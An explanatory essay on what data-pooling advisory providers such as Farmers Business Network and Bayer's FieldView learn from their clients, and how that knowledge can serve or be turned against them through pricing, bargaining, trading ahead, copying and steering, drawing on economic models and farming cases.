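# What an AI provider that learns from all its clients owes each one

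## What does a provider learn from its clients that no single client knows?

Farmers, investors, patients and small businesses get more and more of their advice from software, and the company that runs the software receives what they type, upload or let their machines transmit. Each client tells the company about one farm or one portfolio, but the company can compare thousands and learn things that no client could find out alone, such as what others pay for the same goods. It can use this knowledge to advise every client better, but also to set prices for those clients or to bargain, trade or compete with them.

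Farmers Business Network (FBN), an American farm advisory company that started in 2014, collects seed labels, invoices and harvest data from its members. It combines these with soil, weather and satellite data and sends comparisons back, according to its *Learn How FBN® Protects Your Data*. A member who uploads a seed invoice and the latest harvest figures can look up what other farmers paid for a variety, how it yielded on their fields, and which brands sell the same variety. By January 2026, FBN counted more than 120,000 members.

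FBN is a *provider*, a company that runs an advisory system and receives what its clients tell it. A *client* is a person or business that uses the system for advice, here a farm. The *assistant* is the AI program that the client talks to. FBN's assistant is called Norm, and the company built it on ChatGPT's language model and trained it partly on FBN's own analytics. A *client record* is the data that one client supplies or generates, and *cross-client knowledge* is what a provider can infer only by combining the records of many clients.

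A farmer knows what he paid for a bag of seed, but he can't tell from his invoice whether someone two counties away paid less for the same bag. In 2019, when Farmers Business Network (FBN) had nearly 8,000 members, its analysts compared their invoices and concluded that identical seed from the same parent company reliably cost more in high-yield areas such as central Illinois and northern Indiana. FBN's head data scientist called this "zone pricing" in Harvest Public Media's *Silicon Valley Startup Aims For Transparency, One Seed Price At A Time*. The reporters could not confirm it because FBN, citing its members' security, would not release enough of the data. The head of the seed trade association replied that prices also vary with the season, the quantity and the protection plan a farmer buys. The finding therefore rests largely on FBN's word, and much cross-client knowledge will have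 the same limitation because only the provider holding the pooled data can check it.

Members still found it useful. Aaron Phipps, who farmed 2,100 acres in eastern Illinois, told his chemical supplier that he was paying more than FBN's average for some items. He said that was the first year his chemical bill did not come in 10 to 15% above what he had expected. Before that, he said, he had bargained from a position where "the marketers know everything and we know nothing." His story explains why members hand over their invoices, though it does not establish that they save money in general.

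By then FBN was also selling seed under its own brand. That put it in a *dual role*, which means serving clients while also selling to them, buying from them or competing with them. It has since spun off its crop protection business, but according to Pork Business' *FBN Spins Out Its Crop Protection Business, Focuses on Marketplace and Technology*, it still runs a marketplace for farm supplies alongside its financial and data services. A dual role usually brings a *conflict of interest*, in which the adviser gains from advice or conduct that is worse for the client. The conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. A company that reports seed prices and also earns money on seed has a reason to make its own seed look cheap. Harvest Public Media raised that worry but did not report that FBN had distorted any figures.

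The law handles some conflicts of this kind by treating the adviser as a *fiduciary*, someone legally required to act in another's interest, such as a trustee or a registered investment adviser. *Our Terms of Service* (2023), from Farmers Business Network (FBN), describes a looser, commercial relationship between businesses. FBN promises not to sell members' data or share it with seed companies, according to its *Does FBN sell my farm's data?*. Those promises concern outsiders, but the terms give FBN itself a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use members' data to run its services and "for our own business purposes".

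### Knowing you, and knowing people like you

A provider can learn from one client's history to serve that client, or from all its clients' histories to serve any of them. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call these within-user and across-user learning. Google's Nest thermostat relies mostly on within-user learning to work out when a household likes the heating on. Google Maps uses across-user learning to predict a driver's traffic from the movements of other drivers. An adviser like FBN can do both, following one farm's fields from season to season and working out how farms with similar soil have done.

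The economists Hagiu and Wright built a model in which two firms compete for customers over many periods. A customer values a firm's product at *s* + *f*(min{*N*, *M*}), where *s* is the product's value without any learning, *N* measures the past business the firm has learned from, and *f* converts that experience into value for the customer. Once *N* reaches *M*, more data adds nothing. *N* counts everyone the firm has served if learning is across-user, but only the times the firm has served that customer if learning is within-user.

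This change in what *N* measures also changes the customer's position. Within-user learning makes it harder to leave with every season the client stays, because a new provider would have to start from zero. Across-user learning doesn't have this effect by itself, yet the winning firm earns more from it. Hagiu and Wright attribute this to customers' foresight. A customer who expects to become tied to a firm has a reason to want its rival to stay strong, so the leading firm must offer a better price. When a firm learns from all its customers, no single customer's choice affects the rival, so the leading firm no longer faces that pressure on its price.

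A provider that learns both from each client individually and from all of them together is the hardest to leave. Each client loses something by switching, so each tries to guess where the others will go, and everyone may stay with the incumbent even when a newcomer would serve them better.

Hagiu and Wright do not think this should alarm regulators much. *Data-enabled learning* (2021), their later article for policymakers, argues that people overrate the power of data. Learning often levels off, rivals can buy data or write better algorithms, and in some applications a few big farms, hospitals or law firms could supply all the data a newcomer needs. This is reassuring about monopoly but less so for the individual client, because a provider that can learn most of what matters from a few large farms does not need the consent of the small ones. The model also assumes that data only improves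 the product, and leaves out the possibility that a firm studies its customers to get the better of them in a bargain.

Within-client learning is now a standard feature of AI assistants, usually called "memory". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, mostly in the United States and Europe. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "save", and found them in 84 cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detectable request. About 28% of the entries held personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. A keyword search will miss some indirect requests, so the 96% may be a little high. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost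 the same figure, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search also allowed for typing errors and covered several languages. They also found that the memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

None of this requires the provider to learn across clients. A provider can let an assistant remember one client and keep that memory out of everything it builds for the others. Hagiu (2024) pointed out in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that AI companies were already selling businesses customised models on those terms. Mixing the two kinds of learning is a design decision that clients can bargain over.

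### How the knowledge reaches the provider

A provider learns about its clients most obviously from conversations, in which people are candid. Zaman and Hoque audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. A provider can also learn from telephone calls, which Farmers Business Network's *Privacy Policy* (2023) allows the company to record.

A provider can collect data from connected machines and accounts without anyone having to type it in. Harvard's *Farmers Business Network* describes how manufacturers such as John Deere put sensors in their equipment that transmit data on soil, planting and harvest. Farmers Business Network (FBN) can take in data from more than 60 types of farm software, according to its *How does FBN work?*. Accounts add financial data. Under FBN's policy, a member's purchases, insurance details and crop-marketing recommendations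 "all live together" in one account, and the company may combine them with data the member brings over from a lender. A provider with all of this data could tell that a farm has a good crop coming and a loan falling due, which is more than the seed dealer or the grain buyer would ordinarily know.

Usage statistics can reveal things about a client, even though they look harmless by comparison. They record which pages she opened, which features she used and which links she followed. If a farmer checks the price of one herbicide every morning for a week, the provider can learn something about her even if she writes nothing.

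Training differs from the other channels because it transfers skill. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a lawyer's essay on technology contracts, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records. A competitor would gain little from learning that one machine broke down at 3:17 on a Tuesday afternoon, but a great deal from learning that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead. If the vendor trains a shared model on the records, competitors can benefit from that pattern without seeing the records themselves. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak", and removing names and serial numbers doesn't prevent it.

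The last channel is the engineers or advisers a provider may send to work inside a client's business. There they learn things that no database holds, such as why the firm dropped a supplier, which manager really makes the decisions, and what the staff tried last year and gave up on. They remember this when they move on to the next client.

### What a client can take back

A provider may hold what it learns from its clients as the stored record of one client, as statistics over many clients, or as a model trained on their records. Deleting data and opting out affect each of these forms differently.

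A client's stored records are relatively easy to delete, at least technically. Climate FieldView, another farm-data platform, deletes a customer's farm data and account on request, except for what the law or its own operations require it to keep. Opting out does less than deletion, since it normally stops the collection of new data but leaves the old data in place. Contracts can give clients even less protection. Farmers Business Network reserves the right to keep and use a member's data after the membership ends, and gives the departing farmer thirty days to ask for a copy.

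A provider's statistics usually change little when one client leaves. Suppose a provider holds 1,000 invoices for one kind of seed, at an average of $250 a bag, and a farmer who paid $300 withdraws his. The average of the remaining 999 is $249.95, and the provider can still estimate what he pays from his neighbours' invoices. Opting out keeps his farm out of future averages, but they will still describe it fairly well. Many providers do not promise even to recalculate the existing ones. FieldView may keep information that it has aggregated or anonymised, and FBN's terms make such data the company's own property. The American Farm Bureau's privacy principles, as quoted in Ohio State University Extension's *Data Retention and Availability*, provide for the removal and return of "original farm data", which means the farm's own records and not the statistics calculated from them.

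Withdrawing data from a trained model is difficult for technical as well as contractual reasons. *Memory Undone* (2026) notes that erasing records from a database does not remove their influence on a model that has already learned from them. Similarly, when a user of Anthropic's assistant Claude opts out of training, the company stops collecting new chats for it, but training runs already under way still use the old ones, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*.

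Researchers are working on a remedy called machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on how loosely people use the term, gives the classical definition. Unlearning *F*, a part of the training set *D*, means producing a model that behaves about the same as one retrained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Retraining a large model for every request would be very expensive, so most methods are designed to avoid full retraining. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that most of the theory covers models much simpler than the ones companies use.

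Better engineering would change little for most clients. By definition, a model that has unlearned one client's data keeps what it would have learned from everyone else. If a provider unlearned Phipps's invoices perfectly, its model would still contain the seed prices of eastern Illinois, because other farms there supplied them too. Unlearning helps most when a client, like Brown's manufacturer, knew something that nobody else in the pool did. An ordinary client cannot withdraw the cross-client knowledge that affects him, because it was never in his record.

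Leaving protects a client only in part, and much depends on how the provider uses what it keeps. The provider can misbehave in two ways. It may tilt its advice toward products that earn it money, which is called *steering* and needs no pooled data. Or it may use what it learned from its clients against them, for instance by quoting a farmer a higher price because the records of similar farms show that he will probably pay it. That farmer helped build the pool of data used to raise his price, and he had good reason to, since he also learned from it what his seed should cost.

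## How can that knowledge be used against a client?

A provider can use what it knows about its clients to charge them more, bargain harder with them, trade ahead of them or copy their businesses. It can also steer them toward products that earn it money. Pricing and copying rely most on knowledge from many clients, because the provider has to compare them to tell whom to charge more or which business to copy. One client's data can be enough to bargain harder with that client or trade ahead of it, though data from other clients makes both more profitable.

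### Charging each farm what it would pay

*Price discrimination* means charging clients different prices for the same thing based on how much each would pay. Suppose a provider is the only seller of a seed, and its clients are 100 farms of one acre each. The seed costs the provider $10 an acre. It is worth $40 an acre to half the farms and $60 to the rest, perhaps because their soil is better.

If the provider has to charge every farm the same price, it will choose $40. Every farm buys, and the provider earns $30 from each, or $3,000 in total. At $60 it would earn $50 from each sale but sell to only half the farms, for a total of $2,500. At $40, the farms with better soil keep $20 each, or $1,000 in total.

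Now suppose that pooled records let the provider predict what the seed is worth to each farm. It charges half the farms $40 and the other half $60, earning $4,000 and leaving the farmers no gain from the purchase. It sells no more seed than before, so the extra $1,000 comes entirely from the farmers.

Even imperfect predictions can raise the provider's earnings. If it classes each farm correctly with probability *a*, it earns 1,500 + 2,500*a* dollars on average, which is more than it would earn with a single price if *a* exceeds 60%. At 80% it earns $3,500, but about ten of the poorer farms get a $60 quote by mistake and go without seed they would have bought at $40.

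Pooling has benefits too. Suppose the provider uses the same records to give every farm free advice on the best planting dates, worth $15 an acre. Compared with the single price and no advice, a low-value farm gains $15. A high-value farm also gains $15 from the advice but pays $20 more for seed, so it loses $5. The farmers as a group keep $1,500 instead of $1,000. The provider could truthfully say that its clients are better off on average, although half of them are worse off.

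This also assumes that the advice works with anyone's seed. If it works only with the provider's own variety, it raises the value of that seed to $55 and $75. The provider can then charge those prices, and the farmers again gain nothing.

Price discrimination looks better if the poorer farms value the seed at only $20. If the provider sets one price, it now charges $60, because selling to half the farms at that price earns $2,500, while selling to all of them at $20 would earn $1,000. The poorer half get no seed. If the provider can tell the farms apart, it also sells to the poorer ones at $20 and earns $3,000 in total. Nobody pays more than before and more land gets planted, though the poorer farms pay all that the seed is worth to them. A rule against personal prices would leave these farms without seed, but in the first example it would save the richer farms $1,000.

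### Why refusing protects so little

A farmer who expects to pay $60 would gain about as little by withholding his records as by withdrawing them later. If the provider can class his farm correctly 85% of the time using the records of similar farms, and 90% of the time with his own records added, then without his records its accuracy is still well above the 60% it needs. Economists call the effect of one person's data on what can be inferred about others a *data externality*.

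*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how this affects the price of data. A platform wants to predict a characteristic *X* of each user, such as how much she would pay. The characteristics follow a joint normal distribution, so one user's data can help predict another user's characteristic. Each user's data equal her *X* plus random noise. The "leaked information" about her is how much the available data reduce the average squared error of the platform's best guess of her *X*. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1, and user *i* values keeping each unit private at *v*<sub>i</sub>. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer for her data.

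A user who refuses still suffers whatever leaks through the others. The platform therefore has to pay her only for what her own data add:

*price* = *v*<sub>i</sub> × (leak if she shares − leak if she refuses)

In a simple example, two farms' characteristics each have a variance of 1, and both farmers value privacy at 1 per unit of information leaked. If the farms have nothing in common, each farm's data leak 0.50 units about it, so the farmer will want 0.50 for them. If the correlation between the farms is 0.9, the neighbour's data alone leak about 0.41 units about a farm. The farm's own data add only 0.22, so the farmer will sell them for 0.22. The platform can then buy both farms' data for 0.44, which is less than the 0.50 it would pay if only one farm sold.

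Such low prices don't harm overall welfare when every user values privacy at less than the platform gains, although the platform keeps most of the benefit. They do harm when people who value privacy more highly resemble others who sell. In the two-farm case, both farms sell even when each values its privacy at up to 2.8 times what the platform gains. Both would be better off if neither sold, but once one sells, the other has little privacy left to protect. (When the same prices could lead both farms to sell or neither, the model assumes the outcome the platform prefers.) Acemoglu and colleagues show that the losses can be large enough that closing the data market would improve welfare.

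Competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve this. Users may split between two platforms to reduce the leaks, and then lose the benefits of being on the same one. The model also shows that, contrary to a common argument, people who give away their data for almost nothing may care a great deal about privacy but have noticed that refusing won't help.

*Can we have too much data*, a VoxEU article that explains the model for general readers, illustrates the problem with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. About 270,000 people installed a personality app, and the company ended up with detailed inferences about more than 50 million. The example is not an exact match, because the app could read information about users' contacts directly. A farm adviser would more often have to rely on a farmer's statistical resemblance to other clients, which is harder to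 block because no one has to pass on anything about a farmer who refused to share data.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would remove from the shared data anything that reveals information about people who chose not to share. The intermediary would need those people's data too, so a farmer who wanted to keep his records from the provider would have to give them to the intermediary.

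### When clients gain from the pool

*Too Much Data* assumes that a leak harms the user. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) derives the harm from prices, which makes its model closer to the case of the seed seller. A data company buys information from many consumers and sells it to a single producer, who then sets prices. The consumers also see the pooled data. Each consumer, like a farmer trying a new variety, has only a rough idea of what the product is worth to her, and she buys more the more she thinks it is worth.

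The results depend on how much of the variation in consumers' true values a set of data can explain. Call this share *G* for the whole pool and *g* for what a consumer knows by herself. Pooling then changes her welfare by

½(*G* − *g*) − ⅜*G*

The first term is her gain from learning what the product is worth to her. The second is her loss from the producer learning it too. The producer gains ¼*G*.

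If consumers already know their own values perfectly, *G* and *g* both equal 1. Each consumer loses ⅜ and the producer gains ¼. The remaining ⅛ is lost to everyone, because the people who value the product most now face the highest prices and cut back. (The first seed example had no such loss because every farm bought one acre at either price.)

Rearranging the formula shows that a consumer gains from pooling only if she knew less than a quarter of what she could learn from the pool. If she knew between a quarter and three quarters, pooling raises total welfare but leaves her worse off. The pool helps the provider set prices for both a farmer trying an unfamiliar crop and one who has grown the same corn for thirty years, but the first may well be in the group that gains, while the second probably isn't.

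As in the other model, the data company pays each consumer only for what her data add, and each person's data add less as the pool grows. Bergemann and colleagues find that if the company passes on only anonymous data, the payment per person falls toward zero. The total it pays out stays below a fixed limit however many people join, while its revenue keeps growing. Data with names attached remain more expensive because each person has some traits that nobody else's data reveal, so the company earns more by anonymising.

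Anonymising data protects consumers only partly. The producer can't set a price for one named person, but it can still raise the price for everyone when the pooled data show strong demand. When consumers fall into distinct groups, such as by location, the data company may also reveal which group each one belongs to, and the producer can then set a price for each group. The "zone pricing" that FBN reported in seed would be an example. A provider that promises to use only aggregated data could therefore still set a special price for a farm's county, though not for the farm alone.

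The market can also fail to pool data that would help clients. Patients may need a therapy to very different degrees but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooled data would help each patient correct the mistake, and the other patients' data would reveal nothing about how much she needs the therapy. But the data company in the model can't profit from this sharing, because only the producer pays it. The most profitable uses of pooled data are therefore not always the ones that help clients most.

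Both models assume that the company has to buy the data, which is a favourable assumption for clients. An adviser like FBN receives records as part of its service and holds a permanent licence to use them. It may also be the seller, in which case it can use the prediction directly to set the price.

### Bargaining and trading ahead

A provider that buys from its clients can gain from knowing the lowest price they would accept. Suppose it would pay up to $4.60 a bushel for a farmer's corn, and he would sell for anything above $4.00. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $4.30. But if the provider sees in his account that a loan is due on Friday, it may offer $4.05 and wait for him to accept. He would then receive $12,500 less for 50,000 bushels.

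His own record shows the loan. The pooled data also shows how other farmers in the same position behaved, such as how many held out for a better offer and for how long. Bergemann and colleagues did not model a negotiation, but they argue that their results carry over to other settings in which a buyer of data can use it against the people it describes. The same knowledge can also help the client negotiate, as when Phipps used FBN's averages against his chemical supplier. A provider that is itself the buyer has less reason to show the client the figures that would help him.

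A provider trades ahead when it uses its knowledge of a client's order to trade for itself first. An investor tells the provider advising her that she wants to buy 100,000 shares, an order large enough to push up the price. The provider first buys 10,000 shares for itself at $20.00. Her order then raises the price to $20.20, and the provider sells at a profit of $2,000. If the provider's purchases raised her average price by two cents, she paid $2,000 more than she otherwise would have. The provider needed to know only about her order. A broker who leaks a client's order to another trader can cause the client the same harm without trading himself.

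When each client is too small to move the market, a provider needs data from many of them to trade against them. Suppose harvest data from several thousand farms show yields 10% below the official forecast. No farmer could tell this from his own fields, but the provider can buy grain before the news comes out. The farmers who sell to it that week miss the price rise that their own data helped it predict.

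### Copying a client's business

When the clients are businesses, the provider may also learn which of them are worth imitating. Programmers call one version of such imitation "Sherlocking", after Apple's search tool Sherlock, which Apple updated in the early 2000s to do everything that an independent program called Watson did. Shelegia and Hervas-Drane point out in *Retailer-led Marketplaces* that a retailer can benefit from hosting rival sellers partly because it learns about products from them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to use their sellers' data, but economists have found that such a ban can backfire.

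*Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2022) models an inventor who must pay to develop a product before knowing how well it will sell. Once it is on sale, the platform sees the demand and can pay a fixed cost to launch a copy. The platform also earns money from the inventor's sales, so it commits in advance to a policy on what it will copy to avoid deterring inventors. Because copying costs the same for every product but brings in more when demand is high, the platform copies everything above some level of demand and leaves the rest alone.

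A platform banned from using the data can still copy products, but it has to choose them without it. The effect on inventors depends on which product the platform would otherwise have been tempted to copy next. In markets that Madsen and Vellodi call "experimental", most products do poorly and a few become great successes. A platform with data is always tempted to copy one more of the successes that inventors are hoping for. Under a ban, the next product it copied would on average be only a mediocre one, so the platform is less tempted to copy and more inventors enter.

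In "incremental" markets, most products have middling sales. A platform with data has already copied the best sellers, and the next candidate is hardly worth the cost of copying. A ban on using the data makes the next copy more attractive, because it might be of a product that sells well, so the platform copies more aggressively and innovation falls. Copying without data also earns less in either kind of market, so each new inventor is worth less to the platform, which then has less reason to limit its copying. A ban therefore helps only where the market is experimental enough to outweigh this effect.

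All of this assumes that copying is profitable on average even without the data, for example because public sales rankings and reviews already show that a category makes money. If it isn't profitable, a ban stops the copying and does as much for innovation as any rule could. How well a ban would protect an adviser's clients depends heavily on this assumption. It may not hold for a provider that learned about a client's business only through confidential records, since without them the provider may not know what to copy.

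Madsen and Vellodi also consider a temporary ban, which they call a data patent. A long enough data patent always produces more innovation than a permanent ban, because a platform that expects to see the data later has a reason to wait and copy selectively. For many common patterns of demand, a short one also produces more innovation than no rule. In the version of the article published in 2025, they conclude that flexible rules about what data the platform sees, and when, can always improve on cruder ones.

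The answer changes if sellers know how good their products are before they enter, a case that Choi, Kim and Mukherjee (2024) study in *"Sherlocking" and Platform Information Policy*. Under a data ban, the platform can still draw conclusions from a seller's decision to pay to enter. Depending on costs, either no seller enters and the marketplace collapses, or some enter and the platform never finds it worthwhile to copy them.

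A ban can also affect sellers unequally. Choe, Dubus and colleagues (2025) find in *Data-Driven Platform Encroachment* that a ban makes a platform more likely to tolerate sellers with strong brands and to push out those with weak ones. Little-known sellers depend on the platform to be seen at all, so a rule meant to protect small firms may help established firms most.

Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, show that the more drastic step of banning a platform from selling on its own marketplace can hurt consumers, even when the platform copies sellers and favours its own products. In the cases they consider most realistic, rules against copying and self-favouring work better. Such rules are harder to enforce than a ban, however, because somebody has to establish where the platform got the idea for a product.

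These models describe marketplaces, where the operator mainly sees sales. An adviser may also see a client's costs, plans and failed experiments, so it could copy a business before that business's first sale. The client would then lose the head start that even the inventors in these models have.

### Steering

A provider can steer clients without using what it has learned from them. If one brand of seed pays the provider $8 a bag and another pays $3, the provider can recommend the first brand to everyone. The economist Chen gives familiar examples, including insurance brokers, doctors and shops that receive commissions for what they recommend. But client data can make steering more effective by showing who tends to follow recommendations.

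The two problems need separate remedies. A provider that gives up all commissions can still use its clients' records to set its own prices, and blocking all use of those records would not stop it from steering clients. A client who asks only about commissions, or only about data, will miss one of the problems.

### Why a provider might hold back

Clients who feel cheated can leave. In the first seed example, personal prices earn the provider an extra $1,000 a season, and each high-value farm that leaves costs it $50 a season. If fewer than 20 of the 50 high-value farms leave, personal prices are profitable over any number of seasons. If all 50 stay for the first season, at least 23 must then leave for the policy to lose money over ten seasons, and at least 41 for it to lose money over two. A provider that is short of cash or about to be sold therefore has more to gain from exploiting its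 clients than one that expects to keep them for decades.

Rival sellers limit the damage more directly. If another dealer offers equally good seed to anyone at $45, the provider can't charge the better farms $60, so its gain from telling the farms apart falls from $1,000 to $250. Competition for the sale protects clients better than the competition for data that Acemoglu and colleagues studied. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) likewise finds that competing platforms introduce their own products mainly to attract buyers, and less to displace the sellers they host.

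A provider may also earn more from its clients' success than from taking their business. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, reviewed the research on online marketplaces and thought it hard to conclude that Amazon enters markets to expropriate its sellers. His view needs weighing against his disclosure, in another paper, that he was consulting for Amazon. But the incentive he describes is real, and Choi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Intel tended to avoid competing with firms that built devices around its processors, to encourage more of them.

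Good intentions of this kind are hard to keep. Before sellers join, the platform wants them to believe it won't copy their products, but copying becomes profitable once a seller has invested and succeeded. Sellers can foresee this, and Choi and colleagues show that those with the most lucrative products may then stay away, which also hurts the platform.

A high fee can make the promise believable. Suppose a product earns $100, and the platform could take over its whole market by spending $50 on a copy. With a 30% fee, the platform earns $30 by leaving the seller alone and $50 by copying him. With a 60% fee, it earns $60 by leaving him alone, so it does better not to copy. The seller is safer but keeps only $40, before his own costs.

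The platform could instead promise not to let its product division see sellers' data. Choi and colleagues think a court could check this promise more easily than a promise not to compete, since a firm can imitate a product without copying it exactly. Madsen and Vellodi suggest that a platform could publicly commit to a fixed budget for copying. Both ideas work only if someone outside the firm can check whether it has kept its word.

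Clients often can't tell when a provider is using what it knows to charge them more. A farmer who gets a personal quote doesn't know what his neighbour paid, and the company that set both prices is best placed to compare them. He may put a high price down to the season or the size of his order, and so never think of leaving. If he does leave, he loses the company's planting advice.

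## What has happened in farming?

American farmers began asking about individual seed prices as soon as the big seed companies started collecting their data. In late 2013 Monsanto, a leading seller of genetically modified seed, announced that it was buying the Climate Corporation, which combined local weather data with forecasts of crop yields, for almost $1 billion. Farmers wanted to know whether Monsanto would use their data to set each farmer's seed price, and whether it would trade on what it learned about the harvest.

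Monsanto gave its answers in Roll Call's *As Data Meets Farm Fields, Concerns Begin to Grow* in January 2014. A spokesman said it was too early to speculate about seed prices, but that "we would obviously vary our pricing via a number of different means". The company said it used the commodity markets only in a limited way, to protect itself against risk, and did not speculate. The answer on trading was firmer, but early harvest data would still help a company that trades only to protect itself decide when and how much to trade.

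Monsanto was then launching FieldScripts, a service that used a farm's yield and soil data to tell the planter which corn seed to sow in each part of a field. The contract allowed Monsanto to pool the data with other growers' to improve its products, and to keep using them after a farmer left. Brian Marshall, a Missouri farmer, would not give his data to Monsanto or anyone else. He pointed out that his combine recorded how Monsanto's seed yielded in one row and DuPont's in the next, which both companies would have liked to know. A representative of the tractor maker John Deere assured him that its "first priority is to sell equipment", but did not rule out selling farmers' data.

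Farmers' fear that companies would trade on their data was at least technically plausible. Mary Kay Thatcher, a lobbyist for the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organisation, told White (2014), in *New technology vs. your right to privacy*, that she thought a company with a thousand combines running across Iowa on the first day or two of harvest would have a good chance of playing the market. Hurst (2015), in *Big Data and Agriculture*, told a committee of Congress that equipment makers had already run trials in which machines uploaded their data every few hours. Neither of them named a company that had traded on such data, so farmers feared this practice but it isn't known to have happened.

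Farmers went on buying the technology despite worrying about their data. In the summer of 2014 the Farm Bureau surveyed 3,380 farmers, according to Reuters' *Most U.S. farmers worried about data privacy* (2014). Three in four feared that their data might fall into the wrong hands or that companies might use it without consent, for instance to speculate on crops. More than 82% were unsure what the companies planned to do with it. But over half intended to invest in new data-gathering or precision planting tools, and those who already used precision tools reported 15% lower input costs and 13% higher yields on average.

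In a follow-up survey in 2016, 55% of farmers did not know whether their contract gave them ownership or control of their data (Texas Farm Bureau, 2016). The survey also found that 59% were confused about whether a provider could use the data to market other products to them, and 61% worried that companies could use it to influence market decisions. Neither survey could establish what companies were doing with the data, but many of these farmers would not have known whether their contract allowed the uses they feared.

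### Bayer's trial of pricing by the harvest

Bayer, the German chemical and seed company, bought Monsanto in 2018 and got the Climate Corporation with it. Climate's platform, FieldView, was collecting data on more than a third of US farmland, according to *Big Ag Eyes Cut of Farmers’ Profits in New Pricing Program* (Kelloway, 2020). In 2019 Bayer openly used FieldView to try something close to personal pricing.

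Sam Eathington, Climate's chief science officer, explained the scheme to Unglesbee in *Q&A With Bayer on Outcome-Based Pricing*. Bayer used its own research and the farm's history on FieldView to work out how much a field should yield with Bayer's product. If the harvest fell short, Bayer refunded part of the price. If the harvest beat the expected yield, the farmer paid Bayer an agreed share of the extra income.

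The amount the farmer pays therefore depends heavily on the expected yield. Eathington gave the example of a field that normally yields 200 bushels an acre and would yield 205 with better-chosen seed. Suppose that corn sells for $4 a bushel and that the two sides split any difference from 205 equally. (Kelloway mentions a report that Bayer might take as much as half of the gain.) If the field yields 195, the crop is worth $40 an acre less than expected and Bayer refunds $20 an acre. If it yields 215, the farmer pays $20 an acre more.

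Now suppose Bayer had set the expected yield at 200. It would refund only $10 after the poor harvest and collect $30 after the good one. The farmer would be $10 an acre worse off in either year, or $10,000 on 1,000 acres. Maurice Stucke, a law professor whom Kelloway interviewed, worried about this because Bayer sets the benchmark and knows more than the farmer about how its products perform.

In exchange, the farmer gets some insurance. In the example, Bayer bears half of the loss in a bad season, even if the weather caused it, and the farmer gives up half of the gain in a good one. That may suit a farmer with a loan to repay. Eathington said that farmers could choose versions with more or less protection, some of which capped what they would owe. Bayer's risk is harder to spread, because a drought across Iowa would trigger refunds on many farms at once.

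Bayer needs to know a good deal about each farm to set a fair baseline. If a farmer installed drainage ten years ago, his recent yields already reflect it, so Bayer would not be charging him for his own improvement. If he installed it last autumn, his past yields would make the baseline too low, and Bayer would have to adjust it or take credit for the gain from his drains. Bayer also needs accurate yield figures, so it planned to check the combine's measurements against the scale tickets from grain deliveries. Farmers could also cheat, and Eathington expected some "gaming of the system".

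Bayer's fungicide trial had a better safeguard. Farmers left a strip of the field unsprayed and compared it with the rest, which had the same soil and weather, so anyone could see what the product had added. A farmer has no such strip for judging a predicted yield, so he has to trust the model. In the seed trial he also had to trust FieldView to measure the result, and the company that sold the seed owned FieldView. Eathington told Allen-Stevens, a British farming journalist, that FieldView "becomes the arbiter of the truth in each and every field".

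The trial needed an exception to FieldView's data policy, which in 2019 ruled out using farmers' data for pricing, a promise Monsanto had been unwilling to make five years earlier. Bayer kept that promise for other farmers but asked each farmer in the trial to sign a separate policy that let it use his data to work out the price. Eathington said that more than 90% of those it approached agreed. Bayer chose whom to approach, so this is weak evidence of how farmers in general would respond. Those who agreed consented only to the use of their own records, but Eathington said that Climate used what farmers shared to build models for the whole farming community. If those models helped to set the expected yields, then data from farmers outside the trial helped to set prices inside it.

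Bayer had commercial reasons besides sharing risk. Agri-Pulse found slides from a presentation by Climate's head, Mike Stern, that included a survey in which 74% of farmers said they would be more likely to buy a product sold this way and half said they would be likely to switch brands. The accounts differ on how far the scheme tied farmers to Bayer. Kelloway reported that participants had to follow the prescriptions from Bayer's software. Eathington said Bayer would never mandate a practice and would adjust its yield forecast instead, and that farmers in the seed trial could use competitors' herbicides and fungicides.

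Bayer ran the trial again in 2020. Ben Riensche, an Iowa farmer who took part, thought it might reduce his risk but also called sharing yield data "inviting the fox into the chicken coop". Neither Unglesbee nor Agri-Pulse gives figures for what farmers ended up paying, so it is unclear whether the scheme cost them more than buying seed at ordinary prices. Bayer ran the trial with the farmers' consent, and the price manipulation that its critics described remained a fear.

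In 2019 BASF, another German chemical company, announced a similar plan to sell farmers a field free of weeds and disease instead of individual sprays. Stefan Cramm, a German grower, told Allen-Stevens that he would use BASF's recommendations but would be wary of giving up his data, because he knew his farm better than BASF did. He resembles the experienced corn farmer in the economic models, who would learn little from the pooled data and could lose by contributing to it.

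### Landlords, neighbours and the Tillable dispute

Others besides seed companies could profit from knowing what a field yields. Barocas, Levy and Mateescu argue in *Reap What You Sow?* that data can make a farm more productive without making the farmer richer, because the people he deals with learn how much he can afford to pay. A seed dealer can raise his price, and a lender or insurer can offer worse terms. Hurst added that insurers with good data could pick out the safest farms and sell them cheaper private policies, which would raise costs for the rest unless the government increased its subsidies.

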